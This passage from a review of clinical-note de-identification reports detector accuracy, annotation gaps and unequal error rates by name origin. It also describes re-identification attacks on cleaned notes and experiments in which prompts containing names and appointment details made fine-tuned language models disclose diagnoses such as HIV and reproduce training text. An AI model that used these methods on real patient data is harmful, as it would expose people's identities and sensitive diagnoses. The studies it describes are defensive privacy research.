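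A model trained on one collection of notes can sometimes work well on another. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on Boston discharge summaries, and it found 98% of the identifiers in Alberta referral letters. A larger model, Qwen-7B, was trained on the letters and found 90% of the identifiers in other letters, but only 64% of those in the summaries. The team had filled both collections with invented identifiers from the same software, so the test changed only the style of the notes, whereas a real move between hospitals also changes the style of the names and numbers.

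### When the hand labels are wrong

All these scores are accurate only if the annotators found every identifier. A study published in August 2026 by Palacios and colleagues, from Baylor College of Medicine and Texas Children's Hospital in Houston, casts doubt on whether they did. The researchers drew 100 notes at random from the hospital's cancer service, and three clinical annotators trained by an oncologist marked 5,322 identifiers. The annotators settled doubtful cases by discussion and did not label each note twice independently, so their rate of agreement is unknown.

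The team compared eight language models with Stanford's TiDE and with OpenMed, a publicly available model trained to find personal information. It ran each language model with the three prompts described earlier, which it called baseline (HIPAA categories only), targeted (local identifiers added) and precision (examples of text to leave alone added).

With the baseline prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1, finding 96.0% of identifiers at 88.3% precision. DeepSeek V3.2 found 98.3% but also removed 2,264 pieces of text that the annotators had not marked, compared with Sonnet's 679. OpenMed found 80.1% of identifiers and TiDE 75.9%. TiDE caught every medical record number but fewer than half of the telephone numbers, a category that included pager codes and internal extensions.

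TiDE ran on the cancer notes without the list of patient details that it normally uses, but the local shorthand in those notes is a more likely reason for its poor result. When the team tested it on 49 neurology notes that the hospital had prepared for TiDE, it found about 97% of identifiers with or without the list. Sonnet also left 211 identifiers in the cancer notes, an average of about two per note.

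Over five runs, the targeted prompt raised Sonnet's recall from 95.8% to 97.5% but lowered its precision from 88.1% to 80.7%. The precision prompt recovered a little of the lost precision. The baseline prompt still had the highest F1 of the three, so a hospital that relied on F1 would have kept it.

Many of the removals counted as mistakes were correct, though. The models had removed 414 items missing from the gold standard, including operating-room codes, the abbreviation "TCH" and the name of a building, Mark Wallace Tower. A domain expert reviewed 49 of these instances, covering 22 terms, and confirmed that all were PHI. If the rest were also PHI, the annotators had marked only 5,322 of at least 5,736 identifiers, or 93%.

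The researchers then took the ten notes where the models and annotators disagreed most, and marked the 22 terms wherever they appeared. This added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. On the old labels, the baseline prompt had found 97.2% of the identifiers in these notes. On the new ones it found 84.7%. The number of correct removals was practically the same in both cases:

0.972 × 1,531 ≈ 1,488 and 0.847 × 1,758 ≈ 1,489

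The baseline prompt had therefore missed almost all of the 227 additions, but these misses did not count as errors under the original labels. The precision prompt found 98.1% of the items in the new labels and now had the best F1.

If annotators miss an identifier, a tool's correct removal of it counts as a false positive and lowers the tool's precision, but there is no penalty for leaving it in. Published recall is likely to be too high wherever annotators and software overlook the same identifiers, and adding the missing labels can change the ranking of tools.

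The new labels are also biased, as Palacios and colleagues acknowledge, because language models proposed the terms for review. The correction therefore credited the models with identifiers they had already found, but added none that both the models and the annotators had missed. The team chose the ten notes with the most disagreement, so the 12-point fall in recall does not apply to all 100 notes. The team also wrote the improved prompts after studying errors in these same notes, which probably makes the prompts look better than they would on other notes. A fairer check would have people search a random sample of notes again without seeing any model's output.

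SHIELD's labels could have a similar weakness. A language model marked likely identifiers, then two people checked each note and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. If the model missed an identifier and neither reviewer caught it, the identifier stayed unmarked.

Sources also disagree on whether all the Texas additions are PHI. Palacios and colleagues include hospital names and abbreviations under Safe Harbor's catch-all item, arguing that a named clinic, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a child with cancer. Stanford Medicine's *PHI Labeling Metrics*, which describes the labelling of Stanford notes, says that Safe Harbor does not cover the names of doctors and hospitals. On Stanford's reading, much of the fall in recall reflects a stricter definition of PHI rather than annotation mistakes.

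### Combined detectors and production scale

Burkin, an independent researcher in Ohio, published tests of his layered local toolkit in November 2026. Its fullest version missed 10 of 889 identifiers in the Boston nursing notes, while deid missed 24 and an earlier Stanford and Penn model missed 35. The toolkit's recall was therefore 98.9%, but its precision was only 54%, so nearly half of its removals were of text that the annotators had not marked. Without the trained model, the toolkit missed 31 identifiers and its precision rose to 83%.

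The lead over deid was small enough to be due to chance, and deid's developers had built their program using the same notes. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a general tool for personal information, found only 33% of the identifiers. Burkin had written down his main predictions before the final run, which guards against choosing favourable results afterwards. But he had already seen earlier results on the same notes, which weakens this safeguard.

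On MIMIC discharge summaries, the toolkit found 95.3% of 29,023 identifiers. The test counted only the details that Burkin had invented to fill the blanks left by MIMIC's original de-identification, so it did not measure whether the toolkit could find real identifiers that the original process had missed.

The largest validation comes from Providence, a US health system that has used the same kind of software, made by John Snow Labs, on its own records. Its slides in Databricks' *Lessons Learned from Deidentifying 700 Million Patient Notes* (2022) describe the software, and by 2025 the number of notes had reached two billion. *Automated De-Identification, Consistent Obfuscation, and Regulatory Grade Validation* (Kocaman, Mico and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system hid 99% of PHI and was more accurate than three people reviewing the notes by hand. The system also met the requirements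 for Expert Determination, which capped the prevalence of PHI at 5% both overall and in each record.

A recall figure for two billion notes has to come from a sample, because nobody can hand-label that many. If the notes contained an average of five identifiers each, missing 1% would leave 100 million in the text, though replacing the detected identifiers with surrogates would help to disguise those that remained.

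An outside security team also tried to identify patients and failed, according to John Snow Labs' *Medical Data De-identification*. Because the company sells the software, independent comparisons would help. Palacios and colleagues wanted to include the software in the Texas study, but its licensing terms prevented them.

### Unequal error rates

An average detection rate can hide large differences between patients. Zambare and colleagues trained models on 1,000 Boston discharge summaries with typical US identifiers, then replaced the names, addresses and telephone numbers with versions from other language communities, leaving the rest of the notes in English. BERT found 99% of the US identifiers, but only 83% of the French ones, 80% of the Mandarin and Hindi ones, 77% of the Spanish ones and 75% of the Bengali ones.

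A fall from 99% to 75% means 25 times as many misses. Suppose that 5% of a hospital's identifiers belong to patients in the group with 75% recall, and the rest to patients in the group with 99%. The overall miss rate is then:

(0.05 × 0.25) + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.022

Overall recall would still be 97.8%, which looks respectable, yet 57% of all the missed identifiers would belong to 5% of the patients.

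Llama-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, had much more even recall, at 95% to 97% across the five groups. But it also removed more ordinary text than BERT and ran about 200 times more slowly. When Zambare and colleagues added identifiers from all the language groups to the training notes, BERT's recall rose above 99% for every group. It stayed above 97% even for a group that they had left out of training. These results may be optimistic, because the names in both training and testing came from the same generator, which has few names for some languages.

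The evidence on gender is mixed. Zambare and colleagues found differences of less than five percentage points between masculine and feminine names for almost all models. They also cite a 2023 study by Xiao and colleagues, which found significant gaps by gender and race in most of the methods it tested. Kocaman and colleagues say they checked the Providence system for bias by gender, age, ethnicity and state. Palacios and colleagues did not check for bias, because they had not extracted the personal details needed to group patients.

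### Clinical facts lost in cleaning

Precision counts every needless removal equally, whether the software deletes "the" or a diagnosis. Aghakasiri and colleagues took 500 false removals by each of three tools in two collections, and a computer scientist and a physician judged whether each one changed the clinical content. In Alberta referral letters, 89 of the 500 removals by a language model, Llama 3.3, changed it. Physicians rated 67 of the 89 as high-impact. For a combination of two older tools, ClinicalBERT and Presidio, the figure was 14.

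It would be easy to conclude that the language model did more damage, but it also made far fewer false removals. Multiplying each tool's rate by its total number of false removals gives a rough estimate of the facts lost across all 204 letters:

- Llama 3.3: 2,404 × 89/500 ≈ 430, or about two per letter.
- ClinicalBERT and Presidio: 29,609 × 14/500 ≈ 830, or about four per letter.

The order is different for the 2,000 MIMIC summaries. By the same calculation, Llama 3.3 lost about 25,000 facts, or 13 per summary, and ClinicalBERT alone lost about 8,700. ClinicalBERT had an advantage on these notes because its developers had trained it on MIMIC text. A third tool, Deidentify, did slightly worse than Llama. None of the three tools clearly preserves clinical information best, so a hospital would need to test them on its own notes.

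Precision also does not count errors that a language model introduces when rewriting a note, such as a changed dose, unless the model marks the change as a removal.

Manual review is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. One method compares the diagnosis codes a model predicts before and after de-identification. It would miss a lost test result or family history if the codes stayed the same, and it had almost no correlation with human judgement on the MIMIC notes. Aghakasiri and colleagues instead asked a language model to compare each passage before and after. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with human judgement on the Alberta letters, but only 0.40 on the MIMIC notes. When Zambare and colleagues used the same method on MIMIC, almost every tool scored 0.98 or 0.99. Those scores are weak evidence that the tools preserve clinical content equally well.

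### Why a perfect score is not anonymity

A tool can score perfectly and still leave in details that identify a patient, such as the ferry captain's occupation, because most annotators mark only the listed identifiers. Software that also removed a rare diagnosis or an unusual accident would lose precision, so a developer who aims for the highest score has a reason to keep such details.

The tests also don't account for who might read the notes, what else those readers know, or how hard they would try to identify patients. Palacios and colleagues state that they did not measure whether someone could identify a child from the details that remained. Two collections with the same recall could carry very different risks if one described routine chest X-rays and the other rare childhood cancers. To estimate those risks, researchers have to give someone the cleaned notes and see whether that person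 can identify the patients.

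## Experiments that try to re-identify patients from cleaned notes

Researchers measure the risk that remains after cleaning by acting as attackers and trying to name the patients. A success rate means little without the number of candidates. Picking the right patient 10% of the time is no better than chance when there are ten candidates, but a thousand times better than chance when there are 10,000. Success also depends heavily on what the attacker already has, such as a newspaper archive, a list of the hospital's patients or a set of notes with the names still in them.

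### Newspapers and hospital tables

The best-known precedent, *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* (Sweeney, 2015), used coded tables rather than free text. It matched newspaper stories to hospital records that Washington State sold for $50. The file listed 648,384 hospital stays in 2011, nearly every one in the state. It had no names, but it gave each patient's five-digit ZIP code, age in months, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. Local news stories often give a name, an age, a home town and the reason for going to hospital, usually a road accident.

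Sweeney collected stories about 81 people treated in the state and used online public records to fill in their ZIP codes and dates of birth. A program then searched for records that fitted each person and found exactly one for 35 of them (43%). Another 21 people matched two or more records, which Sweeney did not count as a success, and 25 matched none. A record picked at random would be the right one about once in 650,000 times. A journalist reached eight of the 35 people by phone, and all eight confirmed the match.

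The 43% applies only to people in the news, which most patients never are. For those who were, the hospital record could reveal much more than the newspaper had. Ten of the 35 records mentioned sensitive matters such as venereal disease, drug dependency or alcohol use, although most of the ten were for road accidents. The search also took little skill. Sweeney gave five difficult cases to a temporary worker with no technical training, who found the right record for all five in two working days.

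Washington had not cleaned its file to the Safe Harbor standard, which would have removed the months and the last two digits of the ZIP codes. HIPAA did not require the state to do so, because the rule does not cover states that collect and share such data. After the experiment, the state limited the detailed file to applicants who pass a review.

Matching is harder when the data do meet the standard. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) cites one test on such health data, with a success rate of 0.013%. Sweeney objects that the test merely repeated her 1997 attack, in which she found the Massachusetts governor's medical record by matching his date of birth, sex and ZIP code to a voter list. Safe Harbor removes the full date of birth and five-digit ZIP code that attack relied on, so the test could not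 show whether a different approach would work.

Ford and colleagues also cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, none on clinical text. This is weak evidence of safety because such attacks can be hard to publish. Sweeney reports that more than 20 academic publications rejected her work on the governor's record, and that an Illinois court sealed the method she used to identify children in a cancer dataset.

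### Inferring identity from the content of notes

In *Paradox of De-identification* (February 2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues at New York University tested whether a language model could help an attacker identify patients from the text of cleaned notes. They used Philter to remove the identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients from NYU Langone, a large urban hospital.

Their argument begins with where the contents of a note come from. A patient's identity (I) influences sensitive facts such as their address and date of birth (S), medical facts such as a diagnosis (M), and seemingly harmless facts such as a hobby (N). A clinician puts all of these into the note (X). De-identification cuts the direct link from S to X, but leaves two indirect ones, where each arrow means "influences":

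S ← I → M → X

S ← I → N → X

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a note that says a patient is pregnant and loves dressage, an equestrian sport. The pregnancy reveals her sex and rough age, and the hobby suggests she lives in a wealthy area. They call this a paradox, because the medical content that makes a note useful also connects it to the patient.

The argument implies that some connection must remain but doesn't establish how strong it is, since thousands of people may share a diagnosis and a neighbourhood. The team therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which of New York's five boroughs a patient lived in, or whether they lived elsewhere. They scored it by AUC (area under the curve), which for one borough is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen resident above a randomly chosen non-resident. Guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores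 100%.

| What the model could read | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 58.57% |
| Note cleaned with Philter | 78.35% |
| Original note | 82.78% |

Cleaning the notes lowered the model's score by only 4.43 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share, but the gap could be small for other reasons. Perhaps few of the original notes included a home address, since a model should score close to 100% on notes that routinely do. Philter may also have left in clinic names or local abbreviations that reveal the borough, and the paper does not report how many identifiers remained. Leftover identifiers are less likely to explain the diagnosis-only score, which is better than chance but by far the lowest of the three.

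The team then tried to pick out individuals. It trained separate models to predict six facts from each cleaned note: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether their area was rich or poor, plus the year and month of the note. The models beat guessing on all six, even after training on only 1,000 notes, and got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time. The simulated attacker found everyone on a patient list who fitted the predictions, then chose one of them at random. The overall risk is:

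P(re-identified) = P(group) × 1/|Ω|

P(group) is the chance that the matching group includes the right patient, and |Ω| is the number of people in the group. If the group includes the patient 20% of the time and has 60 members, the risk is 0.2 × 1/60, or about 0.33%. An attacker can accept the two most likely boroughs instead of one, which makes the group more likely to include the patient but also makes it larger.

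Jiang and colleagues tried every combination of such settings, and the highest re-identification risk was 0.34%. An attacker who guessed the most common values would have reached 0.0091% at best. The models made a correct identification about 37 times as likely, but the attacker would still have named the wrong person for more than 99% of notes and could not have told which answers were right.

### What the NYU attacker needed

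The simulated attacker trained on notes from the same hospital, labelled with the true facts about each patient. Hospital staff could get such notes, but they could often look up the patient directly. Jiang and colleagues reply that outsiders could use public records and stolen data, and point out that 1,000 examples were enough to do better than chance. But they showed this only for predicting single facts, and they don't give an overall risk for an attacker with so few notes.

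The attacker also had a complete list of patients that gave the same six facts about each one. The paper treats these facts as a stand-in for sex, date of birth and ZIP code, which appear together on many voter registers. But the year and month are those of the note, not of the patient's birth. The list must therefore show when each person received care and how they paid, which a stolen billing file might show but a voter register doesn't.

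The paper does not clearly state how many patients were on the list. The team tested the attack on the notes of about 17,000 patients kept out of training, and the baseline of 0.0091%, or 1 in 11,000, would fit a list of roughly that size. The list's size matters because Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to much larger populations. They estimate that an attacker could identify about 170 patients in a collection the size of MIMIC-IV, and more than 800,000 among the 278 million people in US cities.

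The formula does not support this scaling. If a list held ten times as many similar patients, each matching group would be ten times larger, and the risk would fall to about 0.034%. The expected number of correct picks would stay the same:

17,000 × 0.34% = 170,000 × 0.034% ≈ 58

Attackers could reach 800,000 only if they had a separate list for roughly every 17,000 patients and knew which list each note belonged to.

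In other ways the experiment probably understates the risk. A real attacker would look for the one person with the matching accident, job or rare disease, rather than choose at random within the group. BERT is also tiny by current standards. Jiang and colleagues expect that an AI agent able to search the web and social media would do better, though they did not test one. They consider the acceptable level of risk a policy question, and argue for stricter access and for telling patients how others use their data.

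### Heart-failure notes with identifying headers

In an earlier experiment with a much higher success rate, Morris, Campion and colleagues at Cornell (*DIRI*, 2024) trained a language model to match cleaned notes to patient profiles. The attacker had the profiles, a set of training notes and several thousand candidates to choose from. De-identification software had masked every identifier it detected, removing more than 20% of the text, but the model still matched 9% of the notes to the right patient. Random guessing would have matched less than 0.1%.

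The team used heart failure notes and chose ones with headers full of identifying details. This choice, together with letting the model read more of each note, raised the attack's accuracy from 5% to 90% during development. The 9% rate therefore applies to notes that were unusually easy to match, and a hospital could not assume the same rate for its whole archive.

Masking every identifier that software detects can still leave others in the notes. Palacios and colleagues found that software and human annotators can both overlook local abbreviations and building names. Some of the Cornell matches may have come from missed identifiers like these and others from the medical content, but it is impossible to tell how many came from each using the success rate alone.

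### Thirteen detectors in Erlangen

The most reassuring results come from *The Text Beside the Image*, a September 2026 preprint by Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues. They ran 13 detectors over each document and replaced everything that any detector flagged. In 400 German discharge letters, only one of 2,800 mentions of a person stayed in clear text. They also tested the system on court judgments, e-mails, and news and similar texts.

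The first attack was an attempt to match surrogate names to real ones by how often they appeared. If software always replaces "Müller" with the same false name, that name may appear in the documents as often as Müller does in the population. With a public list of name frequencies, the attack identified nobody in any of the four collections. Even when the attacker knew how often each real name appeared in the documents, which an outsider would not, the attack identified at most one person per collection.

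The team also tried to recognise people by the words around their names, using other documents in which the same people were already identified. The main test used e-mails from Enron, a US energy company, because the same people recur across thousands of messages. With the original text, the attack ranked the right person first among 3,697 candidates 72% of the time. After replacement, this fell to 0.93%, or 3.94% when the attacker trained a model on labelled examples. The trained attack was still 146 times better than random guessing, which would succeed 0.027% of the time.

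On the cleaned discharge letters, the attack did no better than chance, but it had barely worked on the originals either. With 207 candidates, it found the right patient for only 2.73% of queries in the unmodified letters. More than half of the patients had only one letter, and discharge letters use much the same words about everyone. The hospital had already de-identified the letters, so the researchers had to insert artificial names. After cleaning, the trained attack was right for about one of 138 queries (0.71%), against a chance rate of 0.48%. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that these figures reflect the nature of the collection more than the effect of cleaning. The evidence that cleaned documents resist this kind of linkage therefore comes mainly from business e-mail.

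In another test, a language model had to choose a hidden person from ten names, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. It was right 99.5% of the time with the original court judgments, 34% when a placeholder such as [PERSON] hid the name, and only 11% when a surrogate name replaced it. The judgments are public, and the researchers think the model had memorized some of them but the false names led it to wrong answers. An attacker can avoid this by changing every surrogate back into a placeholder. On the discharge letters, which are not public, the model stayed close to chance with either kind of replacement. A model trained on the letters could do better, and extraction experiments test that risk directly.

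Most of the re-identification risk came from missed names. When the team replaced an item in the e-mails only if at least two detectors flagged it, the number of names left in clear text rose from 152 to 1,816, and the success rate of the untrained linkage attack rose from 0.93% to 5.09%. When every detector had to agree, the success rate reached 25.51%. In *The Text Beside the Image*, a blog post about the work, Maier (2026) advises hospitals to spend money on finding more identifiers rather than on cleverer replacements.

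The 13 detectors together also changed about 13% of the harmless words in the discharge letters and 38% of those in the e-mails. The team measured the effect on two tasks with the discharge letters, using settings that favoured finding every identifier. Software that sorted the text into sections scored 0.749 on the originals, but 0.072 less with surrogates and 0.038 less with placeholders. Software that looked for medicines lost 0.020 with surrogates, but it had scored only 0.371 on the originals, so the result may not apply to a better tool. When a majority of detectors had to agree, the loss on medicines was too small to distinguish from zero, but that rule also leaves more names in the text.

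Running several detectors also takes time. The most sensitive group of three took 58 seconds per discharge letter and found 99% of the identifiers, while a fast group took 0.3 seconds and found 89%. At 58 seconds per letter, a single machine would need about 220 days to process the discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV-Note.

Maier writes that replacing identifiers in clinical text "has become very safe" with enough detectors. The letters support this for patients' names, but 13.3% of patients still had some identifier left in clear text. The researchers also deliberately left all dates unchanged, and none of their attacks searched by date. Someone who knew when a neighbour went into hospital could use the date to narrow the search.

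### Finding real names among the surrogates

If missed names are the main leak, the risk depends largely on whether an attacker can tell them from the surrogates. Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013) suggested in *Hiding in plain sight* that surrogates could raise the effective performance of existing software above 99%, even if the software found no more identifiers. They also called for more rigorous tests, and Carrell's group later ran two.

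In 2019, the group simulated an attacker who had obtained 800 cleaned outpatient notes from a health system in Washington State. The attacker used half of the notes to train software that imitated the hospital's detector, expecting both to miss the same identifiers. The attack correctly picked out 211 of the 310 real identifiers left in the notes, or 68%. It also wrongly picked 191 surrogates, so just over half of its choices were right. More realistic surrogates would probably not have stopped it, because it looked for places where detectors fail rather than for names that seemed false.

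Human readers did less well than software. In 2020, four readers searched 200 cleaned documents from two health systems and found, on average, 27% of the leaked identifiers and 23% of the leaked patient names. Of the items they picked, 37% were real identifiers. Readers from the institution that produced the notes found 32% of the leaks, compared with 22% for outsiders, perhaps because they recognised local names.

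If the hospital's software had missed 5% of the identifiers, only 5% of random picks would be right, far below what either the readers or the attacker's software achieved. Surrogates hid a third of the leaks from the trained attacker and about three-quarters from the human readers. Even when someone spots a real identifier, it may not reveal who the patient is, for example if it is a doctor's surname or a common first name.

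These results conflict with a more optimistic estimate. Ford and colleagues, writing mainly about the UK, calculate the risk from surrogate-filled notes by multiplying three probabilities:

P(re-identified) = P(missed identifier) × P(attacker recognises it) × P(attacker gets access)

They put the first at about 1% to 3% with the best software. They treat the other two as close to zero because they consider leaks nearly impossible to recognise and assume that the notes stay in a secure environment from which users cannot download data. The 2019 attack is hard to reconcile with their view of recognition. Their assumption about access may be reasonable for a secure environment, but it does not apply to collections that users download.

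The formula also covers only missed identifiers. In the same paper, Ford and colleagues describe how a unique event can identify a patient, giving the example of someone who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the attacker had | Candidates | Success | Chance or baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeney, hospital tables | News stories and public records | 648,384 hospital stays | 43% of 81 people | 0.00015% |
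| Jiang and colleagues, hospital notes | Labelled notes and a complete patient list | Probably about 17,000 patients | 0.34% | 0.0091% |
| Morris and colleagues, heart-failure notes | Patient profiles and training notes | Several thousand patients | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| Maier and colleagues, e-mails | Other messages by or about the same people, and labelled examples | 3,697 people | 3.94% | 0.027% |
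| Maier and colleagues, discharge letters | Other letters about the same patients, and labelled examples | 207 patients | 0.71% | 0.48% |

The success rates differ partly because the researchers counted success differently. Sweeney started with people whose hospital visits had made the news, and accepted a match only when a single record fitted. Jiang and colleagues started with ordinary notes and had their attacker name a person for each note. An attacker who can wait for an easy case will be right more often, and one correct match is enough to harm someone.

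The studies also tested different leaks. In Erlangen, linkage rose as detection got worse, so better detection software should reduce it. Such software would do much less about the NYU result if the borough predictions came from medical and personal details, but those details gave only a weak signal for most patients. An average over 17,000 people is also a poor measure of the risk to the few with an unusual story, such as the ferry captain in the invented discharge summary.

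The experiments differed most in what the attackers knew. The attackers in the NYU and Cornell experiments resembled an insider or a data company with detailed records on thousands of patients. Carrell's group needed only the released notes, but it was looking for leaked identifiers and did not try to name the patients. None of the experiments on notes tested an attack by a colleague, relative or journalist who already knows something about one patient and searches for the rest, although Sweeney's match suggests that such an attack can be cheap and reveal a lot.

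AI agents could make it practical to search news stories and social media for the events described in thousands of cleaned notes at once. A hospital could try this on a sample of its own notes before release, since it already knows who the patients are and can check the answers without exposing anyone. It would have to run the search without sending details from the notes to outside websites.

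## Experiments that try to extract patient information from trained models

Some attackers never see a released note but can use a model trained on it. As a language model predicts each token of its training text, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. Much of what the model learns this way is general, such as which drugs doctors prescribe for heart failure. But no general rule implies that a Mr. Graves has a daughter called Joy, so the model can predict that sentence correctly only by storing information specific to him.

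Repetition makes memorization more likely, because every copy of a sentence pushes the model's weights in the same direction. Clinical notes contain a lot of repeated text. Doctors often paste the history from a patient's last note into the next one and change a few lines, a habit called copy-forward. If ten notes contain the same paragraph and training goes through the data three times, the model is trained on that paragraph 30 times.

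To test for verbatim reproduction, researchers usually give the model the opening of a training note and check whether it continues with the original words. A common threshold is a run of 30 matching tokens. The matching text may contain a patient's personal history or just a stock phrase that appears in thousands of notes.

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker normally has the record already and looks for signs that the model predicts it unusually well. The attack produces no new text, but Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, point out that membership can itself be sensitive. For example, if every patient in the training data had HIV, proving that someone's record was included would reveal that person's diagnosis.

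A model can also disclose a diagnosis without copying text from the patient's notes, perhaps by listing the patient's medicines. Such a disclosure is hard to trace, because it may come from memorized notes or from general medical knowledge. A model that infers diabetes from an insulin prescription would do the same for a patient whose notes were not in its training data. Researchers therefore need a comparison group of such patients.

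### Early attacks on BERT and GPT-2

The first attempts extracted little. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston database. The notes were already de-identified, so they inserted invented names to imitate a hospital's own records. They then gave the model sentences of the form "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ___" and ranked possible conditions by how well they fitted the blank.

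The AUC for diagnosis codes was 0.61, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Ranking conditions by how common they were scored 0.93, so an attacker would have done better without the model. Only 0.3% of sentences contained the patient's surname, so BERT had few examples linking names to illnesses. But adding the name to every sentence raised the AUC only to 0.62.

Lehman and colleagues also had BERT generate text. When the text paired a patient's name with a condition, the patient had that condition 23.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for a BERT model not trained on the notes. BERT is designed to fill in missing words and generates text poorly, and the team warned that larger models designed to generate text might leak more. They advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

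Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, tested membership inference on notes from MIMIC-III and two private sources. Their simplest attack labelled a passage as training data if the model's error on it was below the average error on training text. They measured leakage as the difference between two rates:

leakage = P(attacker says "in" | record was in) − P(attacker says "in" | record was not in)

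Leakage from single passages was highest for GPT-2, at about 7%. At that level, an attacker judging an even mix of passages from inside and outside the training data would be right 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Leakage from smaller models was around 2%. It rose when the attacker pooled several notes from one patient, and patients with rarer diseases seemed more exposed.

In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), Nemecek, Yun and colleagues found limited but measurable leakage from Llemr, a model that answers clinical questions. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports that, after training on medical text, newer, larger models gave stronger signals of whether a text was in their training data than GPT-2 did.

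### Appointment details as a prompt

A much more worrying result came from Stanford and MIT in June 2026. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a modern model with about nine billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients. The notes came from 192 small family practices in 44 US states and still contained names and dates. The team chose only patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, to study the people a leak could hurt most.

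The researchers then simulated attackers who knew different amounts about a patient. The least informed knew only what an acquaintance might: age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children. Others also had the patient's name, or the name and a list of medicines. A better-informed attacker had the name, date of birth, date of the latest visit, clinician's name and practice location, which a billing clerk or a relative with an appointment reminder could see. The best informed also had part of the latest note. The researchers removed medicines that would reveal the diagnosis and excluded patients whose note fragment mentioned it.

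For each diagnosis, the team selected 400 patients: 100 with the condition and 100 without it from the training data, and the same numbers from outside the training data. It matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes. The team used GPT-5 to classify whether each output disclosed the diagnosis. In a check of 300 outputs, 19 of the 51 positive classifications were wrong, mostly because they were based on symptoms alone, so a person reviewed every positive classification based only on symptoms.

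The table gives the AUROC (another name for AUC) for patients in the training data.

| What the attacker knew | Abortion | HIV | Average of six diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Public facts and name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Public facts, name and medicines | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Name, birth date and appointment details | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| The same, plus the reason for the visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
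| The same, plus the history of the complaint | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Given only public facts, the model did no better on patients in its training data than on other patients. When it was also given appointment details, the average AUROC was 0.22 higher for training patients, and the gap reached 0.32 for HIV and 0.29 for abortion. The model must therefore have memorized some information about the training patients. Depression was much harder to recover, with an AUROC of 0.58 that the team could not distinguish from chance.

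Prompts containing appointment details also produced verbatim training text in 95.9% of outputs. These outputs copied from an average of 2.81 different notes, so a prompt about one visit could reproduce text from several others.

The AUROC figures need care because the team calculated them only from outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, which were 76 of 200 for abortion and 62 of 200 for HIV. Working back from the published numbers gives about 58 correct disclosures among 101 abortions and 31 among 91 HIV diagnoses. The model made one false claim of an abortion and none of HIV.

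An attacker would therefore miss about two-thirds of the patients with HIV. The model made no false claims about the 109 people without HIV, but its true rate of false claims could still be as high as about 3/109, or 2.8%. Nearly half of the people in this test had HIV, compared with 0.9% of the training patients. Among 10,000 patients like those in the training data, the model would correctly identify about 31 people with HIV and could wrongly name up to 270 others.

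The form of the prompt may also partly explain the jump in the table. Notes in this collection begin with the visit date, clinician and location, so the appointment prompt looked like the top of a real note. The less informed attackers used a loose description followed by "patient note:". Some of them might have done better with a prompt that imitated the hospital's layout.

Much of the copied text was harmless. Ronaghi and colleagues classed 36% of the matching tokens as template text, such as "negative for chest pain". In the section that lists symptoms by body system, the share was about 87.5%. Of the copied passages, 45% also appeared in other patients' notes, and some were in the notes of more than 8,000 people.

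Copy-forward probably contributed to the rest. Of the passages that revealed clinical details and were unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Comparing these with passages the model failed to reproduce would show how much difference the repetition made.

The training itself favoured memorisation. A model's loss, L, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to each correct token, so e^(−L) is a typical probability. By the third and last pass over the data, the loss was 0.112 on training notes and 0.447 on notes from other patients, which correspond to probabilities of 89% and 64% per token. Over a run of 30 tokens, the difference becomes enormous:

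e^(−0.112 × 30) ≈ 3.5%, against e^(−0.447 × 30) ≈ 0.00015%

The model's loss on other patients' notes was lowest after the first training pass and then rose. The team tested the model after the third pass, and an earlier version would probably have leaked less.

### Hospital records used for fine-tuning

Hospitals may also fine-tune a model, which means training it on a smaller set of records for a particular task. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 identifiable inpatient records from Yale's health system. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model's first suggestion from 48.6% to 54.8%. But when the team prompted the model with the openings of those records, its outputs contained 3,192 real identifiers, made up of 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

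Longer prompts led to more copying. With 50 tokens from the record in the prompt, 2.3% of outputs contained a run of 30 copied tokens, and with 500 tokens, 28.2% did. However, the original Llama 3, which had not been trained on the records, produced such runs in 7.2% of outputs with the longer prompt. Some matches must therefore come from standard phrasing or from text repeated from the prompt, so a test without this baseline would overstate memorisation.

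The Yale model also reproduced facts that de-identification might not remove. In 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records, reviewers found 98 sensitive details outside the usual definition of PHI, including histories of alcohol use and a death in the family.

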